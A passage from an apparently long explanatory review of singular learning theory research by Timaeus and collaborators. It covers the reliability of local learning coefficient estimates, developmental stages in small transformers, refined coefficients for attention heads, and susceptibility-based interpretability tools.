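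Three of the four people who wrote the Turing machine paper are at Resolution, but they did most of the work while at Timaeus, with funding from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Papers published so soon after a merger mainly reflect earlier decisions, so they are weak evidence of how much Resolution will invest in SLT once its other teams are complete.

### Success or admission

The merger can be read as the success of a small bet. In 2023 Timaeus wrote that it expected to work on "a broader research agenda" over time, so it planned to expand from the start. Less than three years later, its leaders made up more than half of the founding team of a far larger organization. The launch announcement describes Timaeus as one of the few alignment programs to connect pure theory with practical applications in models with billions of parameters, and cites this to explain why Resolution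 can attract good theorists.

On the other reading, Timaeus's leaders accepted that their theory was not enough. They signed an announcement saying that SLT "cannot itself provide the full picture", and they joined an organization whose research directors report to someone from a different tradition. If Timaeus had fully achieved what its founders hoped for in 2023, it would have had less need of partners to make its results useful.

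The readings are compatible, because a theory can be valuable and still incomplete. The grant gives little reason to prefer one over the other, since Coefficient Giving funded a portfolio, a plan for automation and a group of people, including Irving, whose reputation does not depend on SLT. Resolution's later choices will be more informative. SLT will have justified its place in the portfolio if researchers from other areas start using its measurements when they decide how to train or supervise a model, but if only the former Timaeus staff use them, the merger will have preserved the program without making it more useful.

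## Can the learning coefficient be measured reliably in large models?

Most of the arguments for Timaeus's program assume that researchers can measure the local learning coefficient (LLC) in large models. The estimator gives a number for any network, even when the sampling has failed, so researchers have to test it on models whose LLC is known exactly. There are few such models, and deep linear networks are the most useful of them for testing at scale.

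### The test on deep linear networks

A deep linear network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is much more complicated because many different sets of matrices have the same product. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for its learning coefficient. For ten layers of width 1,000 whose product has rank 500 (so the output varies in only 500 independent directions), the formula gives 443,750. An estimator that only counted the network's 10 million weights would give half that count, 5 million, which is about 11 times too high.

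*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) used this formula to test the estimator on random networks of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights. Furman and Lau drew each network's depth and layer widths at random, filled the matrices with random numbers, and reduced some of the matrices to a lower rank. They passed random inputs through the network and used its own outputs as the correct answers, so its weights were a perfect solution. Starting from those weights, they ran stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) and compared the estimate with the theoretical value.

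They report that the estimates match the theory up to 100 million weights. The match also held when they first trained a network and then measured the solution it reached, as is usual in practice. They plot the relative errors but do not state an average. The test covered about 100 networks at each size up to a million weights, 93 at 10 million and 54 at 100 million. The current version of Lau and colleagues' paper contains the same experiments, with the same settings and numbers of runs, so the two papers amount to one test.

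The conditions were favorable, since a perfect solution existed, the data contained no noise, and the samples were independent. Furman and Lau also tuned the sampler separately for each model size. Even so, some runs diverged, and others had low acceptance rates, a sign that those runs' estimates may be poor.

The comparison with Aoyagi's formula was inexact because the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the perfect solutions, while Furman and Lau measured at a randomly chosen one, where the LLC could be higher. An estimate that matches the formula is therefore either correct or too low. They expected the difference to be small but did not know whether it was.

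### Exact values at chosen points

Hitchcock and Hoogland closed this gap with later results on the geometry of deep linear networks, which let them compute the exact LLC at any perfect solution they constructed. They tested five samplers at two kinds of solution. "Special" solutions are the most degenerate, with an LLC equal to Aoyagi's minimum, and the tests on these reached 100 million weights. "Generic" solutions are usually less degenerate, and their exact LLCs are so laborious to compute that the tests stopped at about 10,000 weights.

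At the special solutions, every sampler had an average error of about zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two samplers that adapt the step size for each weight, using techniques from the training methods RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of settings, and their results varied less. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million, and less clear at 100,000.

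The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. In the small networks, where Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare both kinds, SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at generic solutions but underestimated it at special ones. Larger steps did not fix this and made more runs break down. The adaptive samplers did better at special solutions but systematically overestimated the LLC at generic ones, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Two other samplers, which use momentum, performed best across both kinds of solution at this size. Nobody yet knows whether they would also do best at generic solutions in large networks.

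Deep linear networks also lack some of the degeneracy that other models can have. Their LLC always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions, but in general half that number is only an upper limit. A single weight with the loss w⁴ has one such direction and an LLC of 1/4 rather than 1/2. The benchmark has no cases like this, so good results on it do not show that a sampler can handle them.

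For nonlinear networks the evidence is more indirect. Furman and Lau compared SGLD, in a network with fewer than a thousand weights, with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and rejects bad moves. The samplers gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples. Random batches therefore added little error in this network, but both samplers used the same starting point and step size, so their estimates could be wrong in the same way. Furman and Lau accept that nobody can check the estimator's accuracy in nonlinear networks until mathematicians derive exact learning coefficients for those networks.

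### From 100 million to billions of weights

In February 2025 Timaeus announced that it had scaled LLC estimation and related techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that this had removed its main concerns about whether the methods were practical. It described how it had dealt with three obstacles.

Memory was one obstacle. Sampling takes more memory than training, but Timaeus found this manageable if it split the model and the data across many processors, as developers do in training. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample from the posterior around it. Choosing the settings was another obstacle. Sampling adds a noise scale and a localization strength to the usual training settings, and trying every combination takes too long for a large model. Adapting the step sizes as RMSProp does improved the results and made them less sensitive to these choices.

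A few hundred samples over a handful of chains often gave "consistent measurements" in larger models, although Timaeus had also worried that such models would need far more. It called this result a remarkable empirical fact. In the largest deep linear networks, by comparison, each chain ran for 50,000 steps, and the estimate used the last 5,000.

The volume law makes this finding less surprising. If the samples come from the softened posterior, single-sample estimates have a mean of λ and a standard deviation of √λ. A single estimate is therefore typically off by 10 percent for a coefficient of 100, but by only 0.1 percent for a coefficient of a million. Random batches add noise, but larger models generally have larger coefficients, so a few samples can be enough for the estimates to agree.

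Chains that agree can still be wrong, though. They all start from the same trained weights, so if each stops before its loss has leveled off, they can agree closely on a value that is much too low. Timaeus claimed consistency rather than accuracy because nobody knows the true LLC of a language model to check the estimates against.

Timaeus's announcement of measurements on models with billions of parameters did not name the models, describe the data or cite a paper for the results. The published estimates it cited came from much smaller models, such as the language model with about 3 million parameters that Hoogland and colleagues studied. Even in the 2026 revision of their paper, Hitchcock and Hoogland write that researchers have tracked the local learning coefficient (LLC) over training in language models of up to 100 million parameters.

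Ji, Wang and Sun have since published measurements based on singular learning theory at the billion-parameter scale. They work outside the group that developed the methods, whereas the tests on deep linear networks came from researchers at Timaeus, Resolution and the University of Melbourne. But Ji, Wang and Sun's comparison with a known circuit tests whether the methods find real structure, not whether estimates of the local learning coefficient are accurate. The networks used to test estimates against exact values are still all linear, and the largest have about 100 million weights.

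Frontier models are larger still. Timaeus acknowledged in the same announcement that its basic research had not shown whether the techniques would work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. It planned to reach tens of billions in 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions.

### How estimates go wrong

Some failures are easy to see. The sampler may return no number, or a value far above the theoretical maximum of half the parameter count. The RMSProp sampler fails in these obvious ways when its steps are too large, which Hitchcock and Hoogland consider an advantage. The Adam version gets worse more gradually, and plain SGLD can return a plausible but inaccurate number without clear warning.

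The acceptance rate can help detect such errors, but the published advice on using it seems to contain a mistake. Furman and Lau recommend larger steps when the rate falls below 0.90, as do Lau and colleagues. They presumably meant smaller steps, since a low rate indicates numerical error, which larger steps would make worse.

A sampler can also fail to explore the region it is supposed to measure. In the largest deep linear networks, the step size was 2 × 10⁻⁸, so over 50,000 steps the added noise alone would move a weight by about 0.03. The spring that keeps the samples near the solution would have allowed a spread of about 1, so it had little effect, and the length of the run determined how far the samples got. This does no harm in directions where the loss never rises, because they should contribute nothing to the estimate. But if the loss starts to rise only farther out, the samples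 may not get there, and the estimate will be too low. Hitchcock and Hoogland call it a central open problem to understand what determines the region these samplers explore in practice.

Negative estimates are also easy to recognize. They occur when the samples drift to a lower loss. Smaller steps or shorter chains can prevent this, but they also leave more of the region unexplored, which can cause an error that is harder to detect. In their experiments on an image classifier, Lau and colleagues removed negative and diverging estimates by hand. They say that these were rare and that removing them widened the error bars but did not change the curves.

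Checkpoints from the middle of training cause a related problem because their weights are usually not at a minimum. Suppose the loss still falls with slope g in some direction. If the chain runs long enough, the samples settle a distance nβg/γ down the slope, where γ is the strength of the spring and nβ is the multiplier in the estimator. This lowers the estimate by (nβg)²/γ. With a multiplier of 22, as in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, and a slope of 1, the estimate drops by about 48 if γ is 10 and about 5 if γ is 100.

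A stronger spring therefore makes estimates during training more stable, as Hoogland and colleagues found, but it also makes them smaller. A direction in which the loss is w² should contribute 1/2 to the estimate. With the same multiplier, it contributes about 0.41 if γ is 10 and about 0.15 if γ is 100. The estimate depends on the spring as well as the network, so researchers can compare checkpoints only if they keep γ fixed.

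Furman and Lau avoided the problem in one experiment on deep linear networks. At each checkpoint, they replaced the correct answers with the network's current outputs. This made its weights a perfect solution to the altered task, so the theory applied. But the resulting estimate describes the function the network currently computes, not the loss landscape on which it is training.

### When the right order is enough

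How much these errors matter depends on what researchers want to conclude:

| Conclusion | What the estimates must get right |
|---|---|
| How much data it takes before the intended solution beats a shortcut | The size of the difference between two LLCs |
| How far a Bayesian learner's expected loss exceeds the best possible loss | The LLC itself |
| Whether a transition in training could correspond to a Bayesian one | Which of two LLCs is higher |
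| Whether a training method leads to simpler networks | The order of the LLCs across training runs |
| Where one developmental stage ends and the next begins | The position of the plateaus in the LLC curve |

In the earlier example with solutions A and B, the posterior switched at about 6,100 samples. If a sampler's estimates were half the true coefficients, the predicted switch would come at about 2,800 samples, though the estimates would still rank the two solutions correctly. Developers would therefore need accurate values to use the safety argument about shortcuts to decide how much data to collect, but most of Timaeus's research on development needs only a ranking or a trend.

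Lau and colleagues' image classifier shows such a trend. They trained it with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not reflect the difference. They kept the sampler settings fixed, which is fair as long as the settings suit all the networks about equally well, but a step size that is right for one network may be too small for another.

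Some direct evidence suggests that the order of learning coefficients is easier to recover than their exact values. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often two estimates came in the same order as the true coefficients. With the adaptive samplers, the order was already reliable at step sizes too small for accurate values. But they compared networks of very different shapes. By Aoyagi's formula, the coefficients in their 10-million-weight class can range from about 66,000 to almost 1.9 million. Neighboring checkpoints of a single network may differ far less, which would make them harder to order correctly.

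The errors in the small deep linear networks changed with degeneracy, so they could distort a trend, which a constant error would not do. If a network moved from a generic solution to a special one, its true LLC would fall. Both SGLD and the adaptive samplers would show the fall but exaggerate it, SGLD because it underestimates the LLC at the end and the adaptive samplers because they overestimate it at the start.

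The choice of sampler can also change the shape of an LLC curve. Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked the LLC of individual attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, in a small four-layer language model, using four step sizes spanning a factor of 30. For the head whose curves they show, the RMSProp sampler gave consistent results over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD did. A bend that appears at only one step size may come from the sampler, so researchers who use the LLC to mark developmental stages need to show that the bend also appears at other settings.

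## Does structure form in stages that the learning coefficient can detect?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from four experiments by Murfet, Timaeus and their collaborators. The smallest network has 18 weights, and mathematicians can describe many of its solutions exactly. The largest has about 3 million, and nobody knew beforehand what it would learn and when.

### Pentagons and hexagons

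Murfet and his colleagues first compared Bayesian and dynamical phase transitions in a toy model from research on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time. The network compresses them to two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Its 12 connection weights form six arrows in a plane, one for each input. It also has six biases, which are constants added to its outputs.

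Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points of the loss. In the hexagon, the six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, the sixth has length zero, and the network ignores the sixth input. In a variant of the pentagon, the network always outputs the average value for the sixth input.

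For these solutions, the local learning coefficient (LLC) is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the hexagon does not change the loss, so 17 of the 18 directions count and the LLC is 8.5. In the plain pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions from the count.

| Solution | LLC | Loss |
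|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to calculate that the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 samples. They then drew weights from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and sorted them by shape. The shift appeared between 600 and 700 samples, so for a Bayesian learner the theory predicted the right transition at close to the right sample size. Sorting was unreliable below about 400 samples, and they gave little weight to those results.

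They also trained the network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 1,000 samples. Some runs started close to high-loss, four-sided arrangements, which made transitions easier to observe. Another 400 started from weights drawn from the posterior for 100 samples. The loss stayed level for long stretches at values that matched the known critical points, then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop. The LLC estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative, but in the right order.

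They had confirmed the move from the pentagon to the hexagon in the posterior, but it did not appear in training. The longest sequence they observed passed through two four-sided shapes and the plain pentagon, then stopped at the pentagon with the constant guess. The hexagon has the same LLC as that last solution and a lower loss, so a Bayesian learner with 1,000 samples would strongly prefer it, but SGD apparently had no easy way to reach it.

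Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a one-way link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior should make the same move at some number of samples, but it may also make moves that training does not. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the transitions they saw in training, and was inconclusive for those two. The main kind of counterexample would be a training transition in which the LLC falls, because a Bayesian transition normally lowers the loss and raises the LLC.

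### Reading stages from a curve

Nobody can list the critical points of a language model, and its loss rarely shows plateaus, so Hoogland and colleagues looked for plateaus in the LLC instead. They studied two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One was the two-layer language model, which had about 3 million weights and used attention heads but none of the other processing layers in full language models. They trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text.

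The other network had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression. Each of its training sequences contained pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise added, and the network had to predict the next output. Every sequence had a new rule, so the network had to infer it from the examples in that sequence, which is a simple case of in-context learning.

To find the stages, they fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, since the LLC changes more slowly as training goes on. A stage boundary is a checkpoint where the slope is zero. Peaks and troughs are easy to identify because the slope changes sign there. If the curve only flattens and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never quite reach zero, so they also accepted a checkpoint where the slope was close enough to zero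 and closer than at neighboring checkpoints.

The stage boundaries depend on how often the researchers save checkpoints, how much they smooth the curve, whether they use logarithmic time, and how small a slope must be to count as flat. Once they fix these settings, a program can find the boundaries without further judgment. A peak or trough should still mark a boundary after moderate changes to the settings, but a place where the curve only flattens might not.

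Any curve that rises and falls will have stages by this definition, so their existence alone means little. It matters more whether they recur and match changes in the network. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five different sets of starting weights and data orders. The language model went through the same first four stages every time, but its last stage split further in three of the five runs. The regression model went through the same five stages in every run.

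### What formed in each stage

After finding the boundaries, they searched for changes in behavior and internal structure that happened at about the same times.

| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| Language 2 | 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use token positions |
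| Language 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Some first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form in the second layer, and in-context learning appears |
| Language 5 | After 17,000 | None found |
| Regression 1 | 0 to 1,000 | Predicts about zero whatever the examples are |
| Regression 2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
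| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000 to 126,000 and 126,000 to 320,000 | Many normalization weights shrink to zero, and accuracy gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 5 | After 320,000 | None found |

A single circuit forms over the third and fourth language stages. First-layer heads record which token came before each token, and second-layer induction heads use this record to find and continue a repeated pattern. For example, the model splits the surname "Dursley" into three tokens. After these stages, when the name had already appeared in a passage from *Harry Potter*, the model predicted its later tokens much better than before.

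One of the clearest matches is in the model's use of token positions. The researchers removed the model's information about positions and measured how much worse its predictions became. The difference was negligible until the first boundary, after which the loss with and without this information diverged. The model's predictions were also closest to simple two-token statistics around that boundary.

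Other changes line up less closely with the stage boundaries. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to work together in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably. The first-layer heads continued to strengthen through the fourth stage. The regression model came closest to predicting zero slightly after its first stage had ended. The researchers also chose what to measure in each setting, and with enough measurements some would change near a boundary by chance. The stages recurred in other runs, which shows that the LLC curve has a stable shape, but not that every boundary marks a new structure.

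In the regression model, the loss also clearly shows the first two boundaries, so the LLC helped only in detecting the two later ones. It helped more in the language model, where the loss does not clearly show the boundaries.

None of this establishes that changes in the loss landscape cause the structures to form. Hoogland and colleagues called for further research to test for a causal link. They later softened the paper's title by replacing "drives" with "and", making it *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*.

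### The refined LLC and attention heads

A single number for the whole network cannot show which part is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore measured one component at a time. Let V be the weights of an attention head, and let q′ be any distribution of data. The researchers hold all the other weights at their trained values and let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby settings of V whose loss on q′ stays within ε of its current value. The refined LLC is

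λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)]

as ε goes to zero. If halving the tolerance divides the volume by eight, for example, the refined LLC is 3. It is weight-refined if V is only part of the network and data-refined if q′ differs from the training data, and researchers can combine the two. To estimate it, they use the usual sampler but change only the weights in V and take batches from q′.

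The definition assumes that no nearby setting of V has a lower loss on q′. This assumption is harder to justify for data other than the training data, because training on a mixture of texts does not have to minimize the loss on any one kind of text.

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to the heads of the same two-layer language model. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given only these curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions. Some heads attend to the previous token or the current one, and others are induction heads. The researchers called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mainly hurts the prediction of common token sequences, including sequences with gaps.

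The induction heads had a low refined LLC at the end of training, while heads that memorized many sequences had a high one. Within the second layer, heads with higher refined LLCs tended to memorize more. This partly answers the lookup-table objection, at least for this model. Wang and colleagues needed the curves over training, not just the final values, to group the heads confidently, which supports the developmental approach.

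The two induction heads had almost the same refined LLC when measured on ordinary text, but one had a significantly higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that it had specialized in patterns common in code. They then removed each head in turn and looked for the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, the examples involved more punctuation, special characters and other syntax, as they had expected.

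Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to find a previously undescribed circuit. A one-layer transformer can learn simple token sequences, so they used one to generate data containing only patterns of that kind. On this data, the refined LLC of the first-layer multigram heads began to fall in the third stage, as if the heads were losing information about simple sequences. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads were starting to pass information to heads in the second layer.

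Other methods supported this. Early in training, one first-layer head mattered for various common sequences, but by the end it mattered for matching brackets, the specialty of a second-layer head. From about the expected time, cutting the connection between the first-layer multigram heads and this second-layer head made the model worse at matching nested brackets. By the end of training, the connection mattered little for brackets that were not nested. The refined LLC helped show where to look, but the interventions on the heads were stronger evidence.

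This result is more useful than a list of boundaries because it identifies parts of the network and suggests what they do. But it comes from a very small model. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that refined LLCs take a lot of compute to estimate and say that demonstrations of this approach are limited to toy models.

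### A general solution that does not last

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, returned to linear regression, but with a limited set of hidden rules in the training data. A network can then solve the task in two ways. It can carry out ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits a line to the examples while keeping the coefficients small, and which works even for rules the network has never seen. Or it can memorize the training rules and choose those that best fit the examples, which is more accurate on the training rules but less accurate on others.

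When the variety of rules was intermediate, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression and then specialized to the training rules. Carroll and colleagues showed this by reducing every network's path of development to the same few main directions of variation.

They explain the switch by the trade-off between loss and complexity. Ridge regression has a higher loss on the training rules than memorization, but a lower LLC because it doesn't have to store the rules. The posterior therefore concentrates on memorization only once there are enough samples. LLC estimates supported this explanation.

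The trade-off also suggests why the number of rules matters. A longer list takes more information to store, which should raise the LLC of the memorizing solution. It also covers the possible rules more densely, so knowing the list gives less of an advantage over ridge regression. The network should therefore memorize a short list early and a very long one late or never. For some lengths in between, it should visibly switch from ridge regression to memorizing.

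Of the transformer experiments, this one comes closest to the theory's basic picture, because it compares two solutions that researchers can describe without the LLC. The argument still assumes that SGD moves between solutions in roughly the same order as the posterior. SGD might instead find ridge regression sooner regardless of its free energy, which would produce the same order. A higher LLC after the switch would not rule this out, since solutions that are easy to find may also tend to be simple. A harder test would use the losses and LLCs to predict how the time of the switch changes with the number of rules, then compare that prediction with new training runs.

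Researchers had seen this kind of reversal before singular learning theory (SLT) was used to explain it. Barez and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which in-context learning appeared and then gave way to information stored in the weights, while the training loss continued to fall. The experimenters could change how long in-context learning lasted by adding regularization, which penalizes some solutions, typically those with large weights. Carroll and colleagues contributed an explanation and a measurement that could test it.

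### Why "transitions" became "stages"

In the toy model, SGD visibly moves between known critical points. In a language model, the gradient never comes close to zero during training, so training has no such points to stop at. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual, with short pauses between them, and used these pauses to define stages.

The new term describes training better. The language model's second stage lasts 5,600 steps, so calling it a sudden jump would be misleading. Research on induction heads also shows how gradual changes can look abrupt. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads slowly developed induction-like behavior, and their combined effect sharply improved the network's performance.

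The stage version is weaker as a hypothesis about why structure forms. The LLC should normally rise in a Bayesian transition, but it fell in three of the eight stages in which Hoogland and colleagues found significant changes (the third language stage and the third and fourth regression stages).

These decreases are hard to explain as Bayesian transitions. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC than an earlier one, its free energy is lower at every number of samples, at least to leading order, so we wouldn't expect a Bayesian learner to visit the earlier solution first. In the third and fourth regression stages, the network kept improving on typical sequences while its LLC fell, so the order of events probably depends more on SGD than on the posterior.

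Hoogland and colleagues suggest that part of the decrease in these two stages comes from the normalization weights, which rescale the network's internal signals. When many of them shrink to zero, the weights that depend on those signals can change without affecting the output, which lowers the LLC. They suspect that the fall in the third language stage is related to interactions between heads. The later finding that first-layer heads lose information about simple sequences around that time fits this idea but does not establish it. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of the decreases an open problem.

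A structure that formed while the LLC was falling would have counted against the original hypothesis. The stage version allows the LLC to rise or fall. This change gave Timaeus a method it could apply to language models, but it also means the results lend less support to SLT's account of how learning proceeds.

### Would simpler measurements find the same boundaries?

Estimating the LLC takes a lot of compute, so it is worth using only if measurements that need less compute miss something. Hoogland and colleagues compared it with the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in the regression model. These two statistics missed three of the four boundaries. They rose with the LLC early in the second stage, then began to fall at about 20,000 steps while the LLC was still rising. They turned upward at about 120,000 steps, close to the boundary at 126,000. The mismatch is good evidence that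 the LLC measures something different from curvature, although the comparison covers only one small model.

Researchers can find some of the same changes with behavioral measurements if they know what to look for. To measure in-context learning, Hoogland and colleagues subtracted the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. This difference dropped during the fourth stage, as the model began to benefit from the extra context. Other researchers had already used a similar score to find the same change in other models, without estimating the LLC. But this score is not designed to detect the earlier shift from two-token statistics to longer sequences, which requires a separate measurement.

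The LLC's advantage is that researchers don't have to specify the structure in advance. This would matter most for a dangerous capability that no one has thought to test for.

Barez and colleagues describe other methods that also work without a specified target. One groups training examples whose losses follow similar paths. It can reveal concepts that a network learns abruptly while its total loss falls smoothly. Another fits a statistical model to training metrics and divides the run into phases. Researchers have also tracked predictions of a million individual tokens through five training runs and found sudden changes that recurred at consistent points.

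Outperforming the Hessian and the total loss is therefore a fairly weak test. A better one would apply the LLC and these other methods to the same training runs and compare the changes they detect. If losses on individual examples revealed the same stages, most developers would have little reason to run the sampling needed to estimate the LLC.

### Prediction and hindsight

Barez and colleagues call the match between LLC curves and developmental events the central empirical result of developmental interpretability, but judge the evidence "largely retrospective". Researchers have estimated the LLC at saved checkpoints after training and matched its changes to events they could identify by other means. No one has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

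The same weakness affects nearly all the evidence that internal measurements can give early warning of new behavior. A few forecasts use other methods, though. Barez and colleagues describe one that fine-tunes small models on a task to predict whether larger models, with up to four times as much training computation, will have the capability.

Timaeus's work on stages has not yet produced a predictive success comparable to one from research on grokking. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and starts to generalize only much later. One group explained this as a competition between two circuits that differ in efficiency. From that explanation, they predicted two effects that nobody had reported, including a return from generalization to memorization, and experiments confirmed both.

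The SLT experiments do include some predictions. Chen and colleagues calculated where the posterior would move from the pentagon to the hexagon, but this was a prediction about a Bayesian learner. Wang and colleagues correctly expected one induction head to matter more for code, which is a prediction about the head's function rather than an upcoming change in training. Someone who has seen one run of the small language model can also expect similar stages in another run with the same setup, but this doesn't depend on the theory.

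Hoogland and colleagues' method finds boundaries only in retrospect, because a peak becomes visible only after the curve has begun to fall, and the smoothing uses estimates from later checkpoints. Someone who applied the method during training could at best recognize a new stage shortly after it had begun. That might still be early enough if the LLC changes before a dangerous behavior appears. Structure can precede behavior: in the language model's second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit were already beginning to work together. But the researchers found this with a separate measure of how heads read one another's outputs, and the LLC did not reveal it.

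A fair test would fix all the settings on one network and then apply them to a different one whose development nobody has studied. One team would publish the boundaries, and a second team would look for changes at those points and at random points, without knowing which were which. Finding more changes at the boundaries than at the random points would show that the LLC detects new structure. To show that it also gives advance warning, the first team would have to publish its results before the behavior appeared.

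Researchers also need interventions to learn about causes. In earlier work on induction heads, a team changed the architecture so that the circuit could form within a single layer. According to Barez and colleagues, one-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner. A comparable experiment for SLT would change a solution's degeneracy without changing its loss, then test whether the network still reached it at the same point in training.

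### Stages calculated from a grammar

Stagewise learning can be explained without SLT, as theorists had already shown for deep linear networks. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, found stages in transformers and calculated the loss at each stage from the statistics of the data.

Parley, a physicist at the Swiss university EPFL, generated sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which expands into two or three others. Those expand again, and after three rounds the result is a string of visible tokens. Every level has eight possible symbols. Transformers built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had to predict the last token of each sentence.

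The task is hard because the same tokens can fit several rules. Three neighboring tokens may look like the expansion of one hidden symbol when they belong to two. The network has to use the rest of the sentence to rule out false matches. It also cannot memorize the answers, because there are about 10¹⁶ sentences even among those in which every symbol expands into three others. Parley tested the transformers on sentences of this type, which made up about one in 8,000 sentences in the mixed training data.

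The test loss fell in clear steps. At first the network used only the last few tokens. It then learned to use hidden symbols higher and higher in the sentence's structure, each of which gave it a wider context. Parley calculated the loss of a predictor that used only the information available at each step, and the plateaus matched these values. He also read the hidden symbols from the network's internal activity and confirmed that each one emerged at the corresponding stage. The order follows from the data, since nearby tokens correlate most strongly with the missing one.

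This account does not use the posterior or the LLC. It is compatible with SLT, because the data help determine the loss landscape, but it shows that stages alone are not evidence for SLT. It also specifies the loss at each plateau independently of any training run, which Hoogland and colleagues could not do for their language model. Calculating these losses requires complete knowledge of the grammar, which nobody has for English. Parley also leaves open how much data the network needs to reach each stage, so the theory does not predict exactly when the stages occur.

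Estimating the LLC requires only a network and a sample of data, so it could be useful where Parley's calculation is impossible. His transformers would also make a good test for it, since both the plateaus and the structures behind them are known. Researchers could estimate the LLC throughout training and count how many of the real boundaries it detects and how many it indicates where no new structure has formed.

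## Has the theory produced tools that help make AI systems safer?

After detecting a change in a network, a safety team needs to find out what changed and, if the change is dangerous, be able to act on it. In 2025 and 2026, Timaeus and its collaborators published several tools to help with this. Most of them use the same sampling procedure as the local learning coefficient (LLC). The procedure moves through weights close to the trained ones while researchers record the loss. The LLC needs only the average of one loss, but the newer tools use covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities rise and fall together.

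### How a component responds to a change in the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measured susceptibilities for individual attention heads.

Let φ be the rise in the overall loss when only one head's weights move away from their trained values. Its average under the posterior, multiplied by nβ, estimates the head's refined LLC. Now replace a small fraction h of the training data with data of another kind, such as code. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. It equals

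χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where L is the loss on the ordinary data and L′ is the loss on the new kind. The covariance involves only the posterior for the original data, so nobody has to retrain the network on the new mixture. L′ can also be the loss on a single token in its context, which gives a score for every pair of a token and a head.

Suppose two equally likely draws of a head's weights raise the overall loss by 0.01 and 0.03, and the loss on one token by 0.10 and 0.50. The difference L′ − L then rises by 0.09 and 0.47, its covariance with the overall loss is 0.0019, and the susceptibility is −0.0019. Disturbing the head raises the loss on this token more than on most, so the head probably helps to predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If the susceptibility is positive after they subtract the average over all tokens, they say that the head suppresses the token.

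They computed these scores for the 16 heads of the two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, on 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text. They then arranged the scores in a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each head, and applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in which the rows vary.

The first component accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99 percent in the second. It is nearly the same for all heads and mostly separates the beginnings of words from their endings. The second component accounts for only 1.8 and 0.4 percent in those layers, but it separates the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. In the data, it contrasts repeated token sequences with word endings. The same split between heads appeared in all four networks that Baker and colleagues trained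 from different starting points. The third component seems to concern brackets, though this is less clear.

Researchers had already found this induction circuit using refined LLCs and by removing heads, so the experiment tests the method on a known answer. The method did not need a description of the circuit in advance, but someone unaware of induction heads would have had to choose to investigate a direction that accounts for less than 2 percent of the variance and work out what it meant.

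A simpler way to learn what an attention head does is to remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. Baker and colleagues found that their scores correlate only very weakly with the effect of removal. They concluded that the scores contain different information, but did not show that this information is more useful.

The method was inspired by singular learning theory (SLT) but does not depend on it. The covariance formula comes from linear response theory in physics and holds for any model with a posterior, whether or not its loss landscape has singularities. The sampler and the connection to the refined LLC come from SLT. This fits Vaintrob's view that Timaeus's measurements can be understood as thermodynamics.

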